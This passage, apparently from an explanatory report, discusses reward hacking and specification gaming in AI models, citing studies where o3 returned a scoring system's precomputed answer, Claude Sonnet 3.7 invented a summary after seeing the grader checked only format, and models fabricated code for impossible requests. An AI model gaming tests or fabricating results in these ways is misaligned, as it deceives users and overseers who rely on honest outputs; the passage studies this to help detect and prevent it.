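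Stronger models are also better at recognising when nothing could satisfy a request. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked models for code that could not exist, such as a program that beats a proven limit. On theoretically impossible requests like this, models with up to 7 billion parameters made something up 84% of the time, compared with 32% for those with at least 80 billion. Across all the study's impossible requests, models still complied far more often than they refused, especially when a request looked ordinary.

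### A misreading or a trained habit?

An agent that alters a test may have misunderstood the request, taking "make the tests pass" to be all the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives evidence that this isn't always the explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

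Those answers show that o3 could recognise the problem when asked, but not that it had considered the user's intention beforehand. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain those. But in a separate experiment, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most of the 20 attempts.

Training may also explain this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the reward depends on passing tests, training strengthens a trick that passes them as much as a real repair. Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so METR interprets the cheating as behaviour they learned in training. Gui draws the same conclusion from models that searched for answers when there were none to find, though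 he didn't examine their training.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to testing this by comparing four pairs of models, each consisting of an earlier model and a version given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version exploited flaws in its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks, which fits the explanation because much of this training uses coding problems.

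In one task, the file that should have contained an article to summarise was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. When the researchers told models to skip anything they couldn't do, such inventions fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%.

The comparison doesn't establish the cause. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded cheating directly or had taught a style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. The large effect of clearer instructions suggests that, for some models, the original instructions also didn't make clear what the user wanted or which of two conflicting demands should come first.

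Developers could penalise cheating during training, but they have to detect it first. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave models internet access, told them not to cheat, and had nine language-model judges review the results. The judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but disagreed on 40–57%. METR warns that penalties could teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to notice. It suggests using detected cases to fix the scoring program so that the shortcut no longer earns a reward.
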